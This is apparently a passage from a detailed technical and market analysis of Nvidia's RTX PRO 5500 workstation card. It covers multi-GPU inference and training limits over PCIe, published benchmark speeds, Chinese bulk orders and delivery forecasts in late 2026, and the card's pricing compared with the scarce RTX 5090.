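When two cards run Llama 3.1 70B at 8 bits, each sends only about 2.6MB per token during decoding, which takes 0.04 milliseconds. The fixed delay of starting each exchange adds more time. If that delay is 15 microseconds, the 160 exchanges per token add 2.4 milliseconds to the 25 milliseconds spent reading the parameters. One user would then get about 36 tokens a second, compared with 20 on one card and 40 if the link added no delay.

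Prefill is more demanding because the cards exchange results for every token of the prompt. The table gives the minimum times for an 8,000-token prompt, assuming the cards do not calculate and communicate at the same time.

| RTX PRO 5500s | Calculation | Exchange over PCIe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 s | none | 1.9 s |
| 2 | 0.9 s | 0.3 s | 1.3 s |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |

With four cards, the exchange takes as long as the calculation. Over the H200's NVLink, the same exchange would take about 0.07 seconds.

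Splitting a model across two cards can add little speed. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) split several models across two RTX 5090s with tensor parallelism. For Qwen3-8B at 4 bits, with eight simultaneous requests of 8,000 tokens each, the second card raised the speed from 411 to 530 tokens a second. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was only 14%. With 64 short requests at a time, two cards were slower than one, at 4,466 tokens a second against 4,678. These models fit on a single card, so running a separate copy on each would have been much faster overall. The main benefit of the second card was room for longer prompts.

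A faster link helps tensor parallelism far more than pipeline parallelism. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes tests of Llama 3.1 8B on two small Nvidia computers, before and after switching to a faster way of sending data between them. With tensor parallelism, peak speed rose by a factor of 1.68 at 16 bits and 2.58 at 4 bits. With pipeline parallelism, it rose by only 4% to 7%. The gain was largest at 4 bits because the chips finish their calculations sooner at that precision and spend more of their time waiting for each other.

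Splitting a small model across several GPUs adds little speed, even with NVLink. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports that eight B200 data-center chips ran an 8-billion-parameter model only 12% to 30% faster than one chip, but ran a 70-billion-parameter model up to 2.5 times as fast.

Exxact also found little benefit from using more than two RTX PRO 4500s and blamed PCIe and the need to synchronize the cards. But its test used Ollama, which normally splits models by layers. The cards would then have taken turns, so adding more would have helped a single user little, regardless of the link between them.

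### Why PCIe hurts training more

Copies of a model can run independently when they only answer questions, but during training they must combine their updates after each batch of examples before any of them can continue.

Fully training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. This exceeds one card's 84GB, so the software has to divide the data among cards. With four RTX PRO 5500s, each card stores 32GB. In each training step, the cards typically collect the 16-bit parameters from each other twice and combine their gradients (the values used to adjust the parameters) once. Each card sends and receives about 36GB per step, which takes 0.56 seconds over PCIe.

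Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as prefill. If each card processes 8,000 tokens per step at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the calculation takes 1.3 seconds. PCIe transfers could therefore make each step 44% longer. Software can avoid part of this delay by sending data during the calculation, and larger batches spread the transfer time over more tokens if there is enough memory for them.

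For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same method needs 1,120GB, or at least fourteen RTX PRO 5500s. Few servers have that many slots, so some data would also have to cross a network, which is usually slower than PCIe.

Adjusting an existing model is much easier. With LoRA, a popular method, developers leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. This keeps the gradients small, so PCIe is rarely a problem if each card can hold the whole model.

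### Measured speeds

No reviewer seems to have published language-model tests of the RTX PRO 5500 by early December 2026, although Chinese sites may have some. The best substitutes are tests of the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000, which use the same GB202 chip.

Two more sources cover the RTX PRO 6000. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on two Server Edition cards with tensor parallelism. The hosting company Pulsed Media lists results for one Workstation Edition card on its wiki page *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)*. The wiki is a weaker source than a research paper, but its result for the largest dense model in the table is close to what one would expect from the card's bandwidth.

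| GPU | Model | Precision | Requests at once | Tokens/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B | 16 bits | 8, long prompts | 260 | Knoop and Holtmann |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B | 4 bits | 8, long prompts | 411 | Knoop and Holtmann |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B | 4 bits | 64, short prompts | 4,678 | Knoop and Holtmann |
| RTX 5090 | Gemma 3 12B | 4 bits | 8, long prompts | 346 | Knoop and Holtmann |
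| RTX PRO 6000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 bits | 1 | 34 | Pulsed Media |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 4 bits | 1 | 252 | Pulsed Media |
| Two RTX PRO 6000s | Qwen3.8-27B | 16 bits | 1 | 48 | Luo and colleagues |
| Two RTX PRO 6000s | Qwen3.8-27B | 16 bits | about 20 | 1,494 | Luo and colleagues |

For large dense models, the cards reached more than 80% of their theoretical speed limit. Llama 3.3 70B takes about 42GB in the format used, so an RTX PRO 6000 could produce at most 42 tokens a second, and it produced 34. Qwen3.8-27B takes 55.6GB, split evenly between two cards. At the Server Edition's lower bandwidth, they could produce at most 57 tokens a second, and they produced 48.

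Applying the same share to the RTX PRO 5500 gives about 27 tokens a second for Llama 3.3 70B in this 4-bit format and about 16 at 8 bits. These estimates should be fairly reliable because a single user's speed depends heavily on bandwidth.

The mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, fell much further short of its limit. The card reads only about 2GB per token for this model, which would allow around 900 tokens a second, but it produced 252. With so little data to read, most of the time goes to other delays, such as starting each of the many small calculations. The limit of 380 tokens a second for Mistral Small 4 on an RTX PRO 5500 is therefore probably far above the speed a user would see.

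Luo and colleagues put the number of requests in progress at up to about 20, which seems too low for the batched Qwen3.8-27B result of 1,494 tokens a second. If the cards can read the parameters at most 57 times a second, 20 requests should produce no more than about 1,150 tokens a second in total. There were probably at least 26 requests in progress at the busiest times, unless the software produced more than one token per request at each reading. Batching raised the total speed about 31 times, while the power the two cards drew hardly changed.

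An AI agent working alone uses a card much less efficiently. When Luo and colleagues had the model fix software bugs one at a time, the two cards drew about 800 watts while it wrote and 150 while it waited for programs and tests to run. The whole computer used 63 times as much energy per token as it did when serving many users. Running several agents on the same card can fill many of these pauses.

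Models that reason at length fill the KV cache. Yang and Armour let four of them write answers of up to 128,000 tokens. As the answers grew, fewer fit in the cache at once, and total speed fell to between 19% and 46% of its initial level. For this kind of work, a card's spare memory affects speed as well as the choice of model.

Lower precision frees some of that memory. Across 28 comparisons, Yang and Armour found that going from 16 to 8 bits changed the average test score by a median of 0.15 points out of 100 and cut energy use by about a quarter. Knoop and Holtmann measured larger losses at 4 bits, with scores on a general knowledge test falling from 77.3% to 75.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 62.0% to 58.0% for Gemma 3 12B. An 84GB card can avoid this loss by running a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but it runs at half the speed of the 4-bit version and has room for fewer users.

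A 4-bit model's speed also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. In one format that Knoop and Holtmann tested, the GPU stores parameters at 4 bits but multiplies at 16, while in Nvidia's format it does both at 4 bits. For Qwen3-8B on the RTX 5090, Nvidia's format was 31% faster overall and cut the wait for the first token from 1.03 seconds to 0.45. The RTX PRO 5500 would probably gain less during prefill if Nvidia has limited its tensor cores.

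The RTX PRO 5500 may not need its full 600 watts to generate text for one user at a time. Luo and colleagues lowered the power limit of each RTX PRO 6000 from 600 watts to 400 without slowing single requests, because memory was the bottleneck. At 300 watts, speed fell by two-thirds.

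## October and November 2026: orders from China and expected deliveries

The best-documented Chinese order for the RTX PRO 5500 is for 20,000 cards. News agencies have reported orders for millions more, citing unnamed sources. Forecast deliveries by the end of 2027 are around a tenth of the orders.

### Tansun's 20,000 cards

Tansun Technology (天阳科技, stock code 300872) is a Shenzhen-listed company that mainly sells software and consulting to banks. On the morning of October 9, 2026, it posted on WeChat that it had agreed to buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s from "Company X". Its shares closed 12.4% higher that day, according to 东方财富网's *天阳科技蹭“英伟达”热点 收到交易所监管函* (2026).

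The post did not give the cards' price, seller, delivery schedule or intended use. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange pressed the company for more information, and Tansun published a formal filing on October 13. The exchange also called the original information inaccurate and incomplete in a regulatory letter to Tansun and its board secretary, according to 金融界's *天阳科技及董秘收深交所监管函，GPU采购信披不准确不完整* (2026).

Tansun still has not disclosed the price. 第一财经's *豪购2万张英伟达GPU，300872，股价大涨* (2026) estimates 80,000 to 120,000 yuan per card, or 1.6 to 2.4 billion yuan in all, based on the prices of neighboring cards in Nvidia's range. 证券时报's *天阳科技拟采购2万张英伟达GPU产品 用于AI应用推理等* estimates a total of 2 billion yuan. The purchase is very large for Tansun, which made a loss in 2025 on revenue of 1.78 billion yuan. At the end of June 2026 it had 508 million yuan in cash, between a fifth and a third of the estimated cost. It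 plans to use bank credit and lease financing as well as its own money.

The filing, 天阳科技's *关于签订日常经营合同的公告* (2026), sets out the main terms of the contract:

- Tansun makes a prepayment, then pays for each batch in full before the seller ships it. The prepayment counts toward the last batch.
- If Nvidia causes a delay, the seller owes no compensation.
- If Nvidia cannot supply the cards at all, the seller refunds Tansun's money and has no further liability.
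- If Tansun returns cards or fails to take delivery, it pays a penalty and damages.

Tansun would therefore get its money back in a shortage, but its cash could be tied up for months first. If the cards do arrive, it is committed to the purchase.

Another clause covers audits by the manufacturer. If Nvidia conducts one, Tansun has to help provide a copy of its contract with the end user, provided the end user agrees. This suggests that Tansun is buying at least some of the cards for someone else to use. It has been building a business that rents out computing power, and 第一财经 describes the target customers as large internet companies and developers of general-purpose AI models. (The filing instead mentions customers in media, health care, education and research.)

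### The Reuters report of October 20

A week after Tansun's filing, a much larger set of orders became public. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than three million of the cards, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Reuters spoke to three people, who asked for anonymity because their employers had not authorized them to talk to the press. They did not all give the same information:

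- Two people gave the size of the three companies' orders and a price of about $11,400 per card, which makes the orders worth more than $35 billion.
- Two people put total orders from China at more than six million cards.
- All three said Nvidia had warned customers and partners that it could not guarantee to fill the orders, because demand far exceeded planned production.
- One person said Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested.
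- Another said Nvidia had indicated that it could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027.

The size of the orders therefore has somewhat better support than the two supply figures, each of which comes from a single person. *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

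Nvidia told customers to expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), which is based on the Reuters report. All three of Reuters' sources said the companies would use the cards mainly for inference.

### The Bloomberg report of November 4

Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, also from unnamed people, that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had ordered about six million cards worth roughly $70 billion, according to a summary in Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026). The buyers themselves expected to receive about 1% of them, or some tens of thousands, over the next four months. They expected the first several thousand by the end of December and tens of thousands more around February.

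Reuters had already put orders from all of China at more than six million cards, or about $70 billion at $11,400 each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later presented the $70 billion as an increase from $35 billion, but the lower figure covered only ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so the difference doesn't show that orders had doubled since October. The two reports agree on demand, but they may share some sources, so the Tom's Hardware report is not necessarily independent confirmation of Reuters's.

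The 1% in the headline is a forecast for four months when Nvidia would only be starting deliveries. Bloomberg also gave a longer-term forecast of 700,000 cards by the end of 2027. Nvidia declined to comment on shipment numbers.

The 700,000 figure is probably one company's projection of deliveries to the whole Chinese market. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), another summary of the Bloomberg report, attributes it to an internal projection by one of the main buyers, but compares it with all six million cards ordered. The projection is unlikely to cover that buyer alone, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered a little over three million cards. Even if one of the three had placed almost all of those orders, 700,000 cards would be about 23% of its request, more than twice the share that Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect. For all Chinese buyers together, 700,000 is 12%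 of the orders, only slightly above that range.

### How the figures fit together

The table converts each figure into cards, a share of the six million ordered, and a value at $11,400 per card.

| Figure | Cards | Share of orders | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tansun's purchase | 20,000 | 0.3% | $0.2 billion | company filing |
| Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | over 3 million | about half | over $35 billion | Reuters, two people |
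| Orders from all of China | over 6 million | 100% | about $70 billion | Reuters, two people; Bloomberg, unnamed people |
| Most that Nvidia could make worldwide in 2027 | 3 million | 50% | $34 billion | Reuters, one person |
| Share Nvidia said partners might get | 300,000 to 600,000 | 5% to 10% | $3 to $7 billion | Reuters, one person |
| Deliveries to China by early March 2027 | about 60,000 | 1% | $0.7 billion | Bloomberg, unnamed people |
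| Deliveries to China by the end of 2027 | 700,000 | 12% | $8 billion | Bloomberg, one buyer's projection |

The production limit is hard to reconcile with the delivery forecasts. If Nvidia made three million cards in 2027 and sent 700,000 to China, it would have 2.3 million left for other countries. Buyers there are unlikely to want that many, since they can get an RTX PRO 6000 with more memory and higher bandwidth. Three million is more likely a ceiling, and Nvidia probably plans to make far fewer. It is also possible that the 5% to 10% applied only to some partners or to the first deliveries.

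The orders are large even for Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue, reported on November 17, was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If Nvidia filled all the Chinese orders, they would come to about 60% of that amount, and the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone would come to about 30%.

The expected deliveries are worth much less. At $11,400 each, 700,000 cards would bring in $8 billion over more than a year, which is less than 2% of the $460 billion that Nvidia's annual sales would exceed at the November rate. Nvidia would receive less than $8 billion if the $11,400 includes a margin for its partners.

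### Why orders can exceed what buyers need

A company that expects a supplier to ration a product has a reason to order more than it needs. Suppose Nvidia has 100 cards and divides them in proportion to orders, and two companies need 100 each. If both order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 300, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. The second company can protect itself by also ordering 300, which brings each back to 50. Total orders have then risen from 200 to 600, although neither company needs or receives more cards than before.

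Supply-chain researchers use the term "shortage gaming" for ordering more than you need because you expect to receive only part of your order. A Chinese company that needs 50,000 RTX PRO 5500s and expects to receive 10% of its order would have to order 500,000. When buyers expect a smaller share, they order more, which lowers the share further.

The total could also count the same demand twice. An internet company might order cards directly and also arrange to rent some from a company like Tansun, which places its own orders. Both orders would appear in the national total, even if the internet company would cancel one as soon as the other arrived.

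Buyers are less likely to exaggerate their orders when backing out is expensive. Tansun's contract makes it expensive, so ordering cards it did not want would be a considerable risk. When Chinese companies ordered Nvidia's more powerful H200, Nvidia imposed even stricter terms, requiring full payment in advance and allowing no cancellations, refunds or changes, according to Capital Brief. The RTX PRO 5500 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are good evidence of real demand if the companies accepted similar terms, but much weaker evidence if they only told Nvidia how many cards they would like. Reuters refers to "quantities requested" as well as "orders", so at least some of the six million may be requests without a firm commitment.

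The H200 orders are also a rough check on whether six million is believable. Capital Brief reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Those orders were worth at least $54 billion. Six million RTX PRO 5500s have the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.75 million H200s, and at most the computing speed of about 1.8 million. So Chinese companies had already tried to buy a similar amount of computing power for a similar amount of money. But the H200 was also in short supply, so those orders may have been inflated too.

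Six million cards at 600 watts each would draw 3.6 gigawatts, about the output of three or four large nuclear reactors, and the host computers and cooling would need more power. Chinese companies could not install that many cards at once, but they could spread the work over several years.

The shortage seems real. The RTX PRO 6000D's price in China doubled after Nvidia stopped making it, and the prices buyers pay are better evidence of demand than their orders, which they can easily inflate. There is good reason to believe that Chinese companies want many more cards than the 700,000 they expect to receive, but much less reason to believe that they need six million.

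### Why buyers wanted this card after passing over the RTX PRO 6000D

The new card has nearly the same hardware as the RTX PRO 6000D, but at $11,400 it costs over 60% more than the 6000D reportedly did in 2025. The main change since then has been in the buyers' situation.

In 2025 Chinese companies had a reason to wait, because they hoped the US would soon allow the sale of more powerful chips. That hope faded as the restrictions continued and computing power stayed scarce, two of Reuters' sources said, according to Stan. The US did license H200 sales, but Chinese companies could not rely on getting the chips. ByteDance and Tencent received some of the first shipments, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

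Interest in 2025 was also greater than it later seemed. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of RTX PRO 6000Ds before China's internet regulator told them to cancel, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). That is still a tiny fraction of six million, so the regulator's order explains only part of the difference.

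Renting chips abroad had been another way to get computing power, but Nvidia was making that harder too. Its cloud partners outside China now face a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A rack of B300s, which the US bars Nvidia from selling to Chinese buyers, had reached $2.8 million on the black market.

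Chinese chips could not fill the gap. Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, are still behind Nvidia in technology and production capacity, Europa Press reports. Radar Digital adds that they and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, have trouble getting advanced components.

Inference also suited the card, because a company with many users can run separate copies of a model and hardly needs the fast links between chips that the RTX PRO 5500 lacks.

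According to Europa Press's summary, Bloomberg concluded that the shortage will make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up with the best American models. The effect may be less direct, since the buyers mainly want the cards to run finished models. Too few cards would first limit how many people they can serve and how long their models can reason about each question. It could also slow development, because developers now train models partly on answers the models generate, which requires inference.

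Chinese developers have also found ways to manage with fewer chips. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's own tests, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at coding and came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why Nvidia cannot make enough

Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Nvidia has to decide which products get its share of TSMC's capacity. According to Stan, two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of that capacity from 2027 to Rubin, its next platform for large data centers. TSMC declined to comment.

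TSMC makes chips on wafers 300 millimeters across, each with room for roughly 70 chips as large as GB202. Even if every chip worked, the Chinese orders for six million cards would take about 86,000 wafers, and the 700,000 cards in the buyer's projection would take about 10,000. Nvidia also needs GB202 chips for the RTX 5090 and its other large workstation cards.

TSMC makes GB202, the RTX PRO 5500's chip, with a process from its 5-nanometer generation and Rubin's GPUs with a newer 3-nanometer process. The two processes use much of the same equipment, and TSMC has been converting some of its 5-nanometer capacity to 3-nanometer, so more Rubin chips can mean fewer 5-nanometer chips. Nvidia's existing Blackwell data-center chips compete with GB202 more directly because they come from the same generation of production lines.

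Nvidia has a strong financial reason to put data-center chips first. Europa Press reports that Nvidia is prioritizing its most advanced products, which have higher margins. The H200 sold for about $27,000 with a chip of 814 square millimeters, or about $33 per square millimeter. The RTX PRO 5500 sells for $11,400 with a chip of 750 square millimeters, or about $15 per square millimeter. Part of the H200's price pays for its expensive high-bandwidth memory, so the difference in profit is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, a company with a fixed number of wafers and more customers than it can serve would rather make the H200, and the same reasoning applies to Nvidia's newer data-center chips.

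The RTX PRO 5500 does not need the specialized packaging that high-bandwidth memory requires. Shortages of that packaging have often limited production of data-center chips, but Nvidia could make more RTX PRO 5500s even when the packaging lines are full, as long as it had the wafers and the memory.

Memory could well be the next limit on production. Each card uses 28 memory chips of 3GB, so six million cards would need 168 million chips, and even 700,000 cards would need almost 20 million. Memory was already scarce in 2026, and the companies that make GDDR7 also make high-bandwidth memory and ordinary computer memory, so they can shift some production to whichever is most profitable. Nvidia may therefore have to pay more for GDDR7 or make fewer cards.

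The projection of 700,000 cards assumes that Nvidia will increase production during 2027, Europa Press notes, and the number could change with available capacity. Chinese buyers could get fewer than 700,000 if Rubin sold as well as Reuters' sources expected, while weaker demand for Rubin would give Nvidia more reason to use its capacity for workstation cards.

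## What the card costs and the shortage of the RTX 5090

In November 2026 a US reseller offered the RTX PRO 5500 for $17,408. Chinese companies had ordered it at about $11,400 a card. The RTX 5090 gaming card, which has the same number of working SMs, launched at $1,999 in 2025. By October 2026 it had almost disappeared from shops and cost $8,500 on Amazon. Leakers reported that Nvidia was moving the chips to professional cards, while Nvidia blamed a shortage of memory and other components.

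### The price in the US and in China

In the US, SHI Government Solutions listed a PNY-made RTX PRO 5500 at $17,999 and sold it for $17,408, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Megjelent az NVIDIA RTX PRO 5500 munkaállomás-kártya* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu is a small Hungarian site, but TechRadar gives the same list price. Nvidia set no recommended prices when it announced the range, so PNY or SHI probably set the list price.

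SHI's price of $17,408 for the RTX PRO 5500 is odd, because Nvidia's own marketplace had the better RTX PRO 6000 for $16,000 at the time. Part of the explanation may be that SHI is expensive. In July it charged $15,900 for the RTX PRO 6000, about 20% more than the $13,250 Nvidia had been asking in June. If SHI still charged 20% more than Nvidia in November, its RTX PRO 6000 would have cost about $19,000, more than its RTX PRO 5500. But a buyer who can order from either seller has little reason to choose the RTX PRO 5500 at SHI's price.

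The $11,400 price in the Chinese orders is near the bottom of the range 第一财经 had estimated for Tansun's 20,000 cards. SHI's price is 53% higher, but it is for a single card, whereas the Chinese companies ordered in bulk for delivery in 2027.

No other retailer or system builder seems to have published a price by early December, which is unsurprising because the card's first commercial deliveries to China were still months away.

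### Cost per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth

The last known price of the 72GB RTX PRO 5000, $9,999, dates from December 2025 and is probably far too low for late 2026, given how much the price of the 48GB version has risen. The 48GB card cost $4,569 at launch, $5,532 at CDW in April 2026, and $6,913 in July at CDW-G, CDW's public-sector shop. Its list price rose from $6,999 to $8,999 between April and July, and SHI was already showing the higher list price in June.

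These prices give two simple estimates for the 72GB card. Raising the 48GB card's list price by half, because the 72GB card has 50% more memory, gives about $13,500. Raising the $9,999 by 51%, the increase in the 48GB card's selling price since launch, gives about $15,100. Both use summer prices, so the card may have cost more by November.

| Card | Price in 2026 | Per GB of memory | Per GB/s of bandwidth |
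|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 from SHI | $17,408 (November) | $207 | $12.45 |
| RTX PRO 5500 in Chinese orders | $11,400 (October) | $136 | $8.15 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $16,000 (November) | $167 | $8.93 |
| RTX PRO 5000, 72GB | $13,500 to $15,100 (estimate) | $188 to $210 | $10.04 to $11.24 |
| RTX 5090 | $8,500 (October) | $266 | $4.74 |

The RTX PRO 5500 has the lowest price per gigabyte of memory in the table at the Chinese price, but at SHI's price it is worse value than the RTX PRO 6000 on both measures.

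The RTX 5090 is still by far the cheapest source of memory bandwidth, which makes it attractive for language models that fit in 32GB. Its memory used to be cheap too, costing $62 per gigabyte at the card's launch price. When the card sells for more than about $5,300, it costs more per gigabyte than an RTX PRO 6000.

### What the extra 52GB can explain

Nvidia builds the RTX 5090's 32GB from 2GB chips and the RTX PRO 5500's 84GB from 3GB chips. In summer 2026 a 2GB GDDR7 chip cost about $20 and a 3GB chip $60 to $70, according to TechSpot, which took the figures from unnamed sources of the website VideoCardz. The memory for each card would then cost:

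- RTX 5090: 16 × $20 = $320
- RTX PRO 5500: 28 × $60 to $70 = $1,680 to $1,960

The difference is $1,360 to $1,640. That is about a tenth of the $16,000 gap between the RTX 5090's launch price and SHI's list price, and about a sixth of the $9,400 gap between the launch price and the Chinese price.

Memory prices may have risen since the summer, but they can't have risen nearly enough to change this. For memory to explain the whole difference at the Chinese price, a 3GB chip would have to cost about $350, or $580 at SHI's price.

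Companies also add a margin to the cost of parts. If Nvidia wanted to keep 75% of the selling price as gross profit, it would charge four times the cost of the extra memory, or $5,400 to $6,600. Counted at that price rather than at cost, the memory accounts for well over half the difference at the Chinese price and a little over a third at SHI's.

Professional drivers, software certification and support also add to the price. The RTX PRO 6000 is the best guide to how much they add. It cost $6,566 more than the RTX 5090 when both were new. Its additional memory would cost $1,600 to $1,900 at summer 2026 prices, which leaves nearly $5,000 for its professional features and 18 more SMs. Drivers and certification probably cost Nvidia much less than this per card. Engineering firms were willing to pay the difference, and Nvidia could charge it because the RTX 5090 had too little memory to compete.

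Scarcity explains much of the rest. The RTX PRO 6000's price rose by $7,435 between March 2025 and August 2026, although its drivers, certification and support stayed essentially the same. All its memory chips together cost at most $2,240 in summer 2026, so higher memory prices can explain no more than that much of the increase. The remaining increase, more than $5,000, must come from scarcity or other costs.

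The table applies these estimates to the RTX PRO 5500. They are rough, especially the second row.

| Part of the difference from $1,999 | SHI list price | Chinese orders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory, at cost | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Professional premium, as in 2025 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Scarcity, other costs and sellers' margins | $9,500 | $2,900 |
| Total | $16,000 | $9,400 |

The $1,999 price is out of date as a comparison. At $8,500, the RTX 5090 cost only $2,900 less than an RTX PRO 5500 in the Chinese orders, and the extra memory accounts for about half of the difference. But Nvidia does not necessarily benefit from the RTX 5090's higher price, because retailers and resellers may keep much of the increase.

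### Why the two cards compete for the same chips

TechRadar points out that the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 5500 are the only cards in the range with 170 working SMs. Chips with 170 to 187 working SMs have too few for the RTX PRO 6000, so until September 2026 their main use was the RTX 5090. Nvidia could put them in an RTX PRO 5000 instead, but it would have to switch off at least 60 working SMs.

The RTX PRO 5500 is a much more profitable use of these chips for Nvidia than the RTX 5090. Once the cost of the memory is subtracted, its Chinese price leaves about $9,600 for the chip, the rest of the card and profit, while the RTX 5090's launch price leaves about $1,700. Nvidia's partners take a share of both prices, but the difference is large enough that this hardly affects the comparison.

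A financial incentive does not prove that Nvidia acted on it. The evidence that it did comes mostly from unnamed people.

### The leaks of October 10

On October 10, 2026, an account called hongxing2020 posted what it called a factory notice. According to the notice, Nvidia would stop making every version of the RTX 5090, including the Chinese ones, and a new RTX 5080 with 24GB of memory would become the top gaming card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* quotes the notice but calls the claim unverified and says the factory is unknown. A second account, MEGAsizeGPU, wrote that "all future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive".

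People who track graphics cards follow both accounts, and Tom's Hardware considers hongxing2020 well informed. But neither account named a source, and both may have heard the claim from the same person, so the posts alone are weak evidence. Anyone can check their predictions, though, because the notice also stated that Nvidia would discontinue the 16GB RTX 5080.

### Jeff Fisher's statement of October 16

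Six days later, reporters asked Jeff Fisher, the senior vice president in charge of Nvidia's gaming business, about the rumor at a Taipei launch party for RTX Spark, Nvidia's new PC chip. Fisher said Nvidia had not discontinued the RTX 5090 and would keep shipping it, though capacity was somewhat limited and the card's chip had other variants (羽神翼, 2026, *NVIDIA：GeForce RTX 5090沒有停產，會繼續出貨*).

A Central News Agency report, Newtalk新聞's *傳旗艦顯卡RTX 5090停產 輝達高層駁斥：將持續供貨* (2026), quotes Fisher calling the RTX 5090 a "super important part" of Nvidia's range. He said supply limits affected the whole world, not only Nvidia, and argued that without GeForce, its gaming brand, Nvidia would not be the company it is today.

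Fisher's denial is the best source on whether Nvidia discontinued the RTX 5090. He spoke publicly under his own name, he would know, and more than one outlet reported the same answer. A false denial could get Nvidia into trouble with investors and partners. Fisher's interest in calming customers is not a good reason to think he was lying.

His answer leaves open whether Nvidia is giving most of the chips to professional cards, which it could do while still making the RTX 5090. TechRadar makes this point and notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it divides GB202 chips among its products. He may even have been acknowledging that other cards need the same chips when he mentioned "other variants". But the remark is too brief to be strong evidence, especially since the published quotation is a translation and the reporter added the word "chip" in brackets.

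### The board partner

Most RTX 5090s come from board partners, companies such as Asus and MSI that buy the chip and memory from Nvidia and build the card around them. About ten days after Fisher's statement, the German overclocker der8auer reported that an unnamed partner could no longer order Nvidia's kit of a GB202 chip and 32GB of memory. The partner could not place a backorder either, though this had been possible in earlier shortages, according to TweakPC's *RTX 5090 laut Aussagen eines NVIDIA-Partners vor dem Aus* (2026). Nvidia had not told the partner that the card was at the end of its life.

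This is better evidence than the leaks because a board partner knows first-hand what it can order, and der8auer has a public reputation to protect. The partner's account also includes a detail that supports Nvidia, which someone trying to start a rumor would probably have left out. Schilling adds in *GeForce RTX 5090* that suppliers expected fewer orders.

Still, this is one company's experience, reported secondhand, and Nvidia may have been supplying larger partners first. The report also doesn't show whether Nvidia had moved the chips elsewhere or run out of memory. Nvidia sells the two together as a kit, so either would have prevented the partner from ordering. Nvidia's refusal of backorders is harder to explain by a temporary shortage, since it could have accepted orders for later delivery. Perhaps it did not want to commit to a price while memory costs were rising.

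### Stock and prices in shops

Several retailers and Nvidia seemed to drop the RTX 5090 in mid-October. The American chain Micro Center marked it "Not Carried", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*. In *RIP GeForce RTX 5090*, Olšan called the cancellation official and reported that Nvidia had removed the card from its website.

That conclusion was premature. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Nvidia cáfolta az RTX 5090 leállítását* (2026) reports that by October 18 the RTX 5090 was back on Nvidia's product page at $1,999, although customers could not order it from Nvidia's shop. 凤凰网's *英伟达否认RTX 5090停产传闻，承认供应链产能受限* (2026) notes that a shortage does not necessarily mean a card has been discontinued.

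| Date in 2026 | RTX 5090 price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | over $5,000 for the cheapest US listings | TweakTown |
| October 10 | over $8,000 | Lilly |
| October 17 | $8,500 on Amazon | Tom's Hardware |
| October 18 | up to €7,000 in Europe | HardverFokusz.hu |

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) gives the September price. *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) gives the price on the day of the leaks, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* gives the Amazon price a week later.

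Most of the price increase seems to have come before the leaks became widely known, although rumors that a product is ending can cause a shortage because people rush to buy it and resellers hold on to their stock. Europe may have run short later than the US. A price tracker in *RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell* (2026), from the French site Le Comptoir du Hardware, showed 42 RTX 5090 listings in stock at €2,423 to €4,302. The data apparently dates from around mid-September.

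Prices show that buyers wanted more cards than they could find, but not whether Nvidia was shipping fewer cards or customers were buying more.

### Scarce memory

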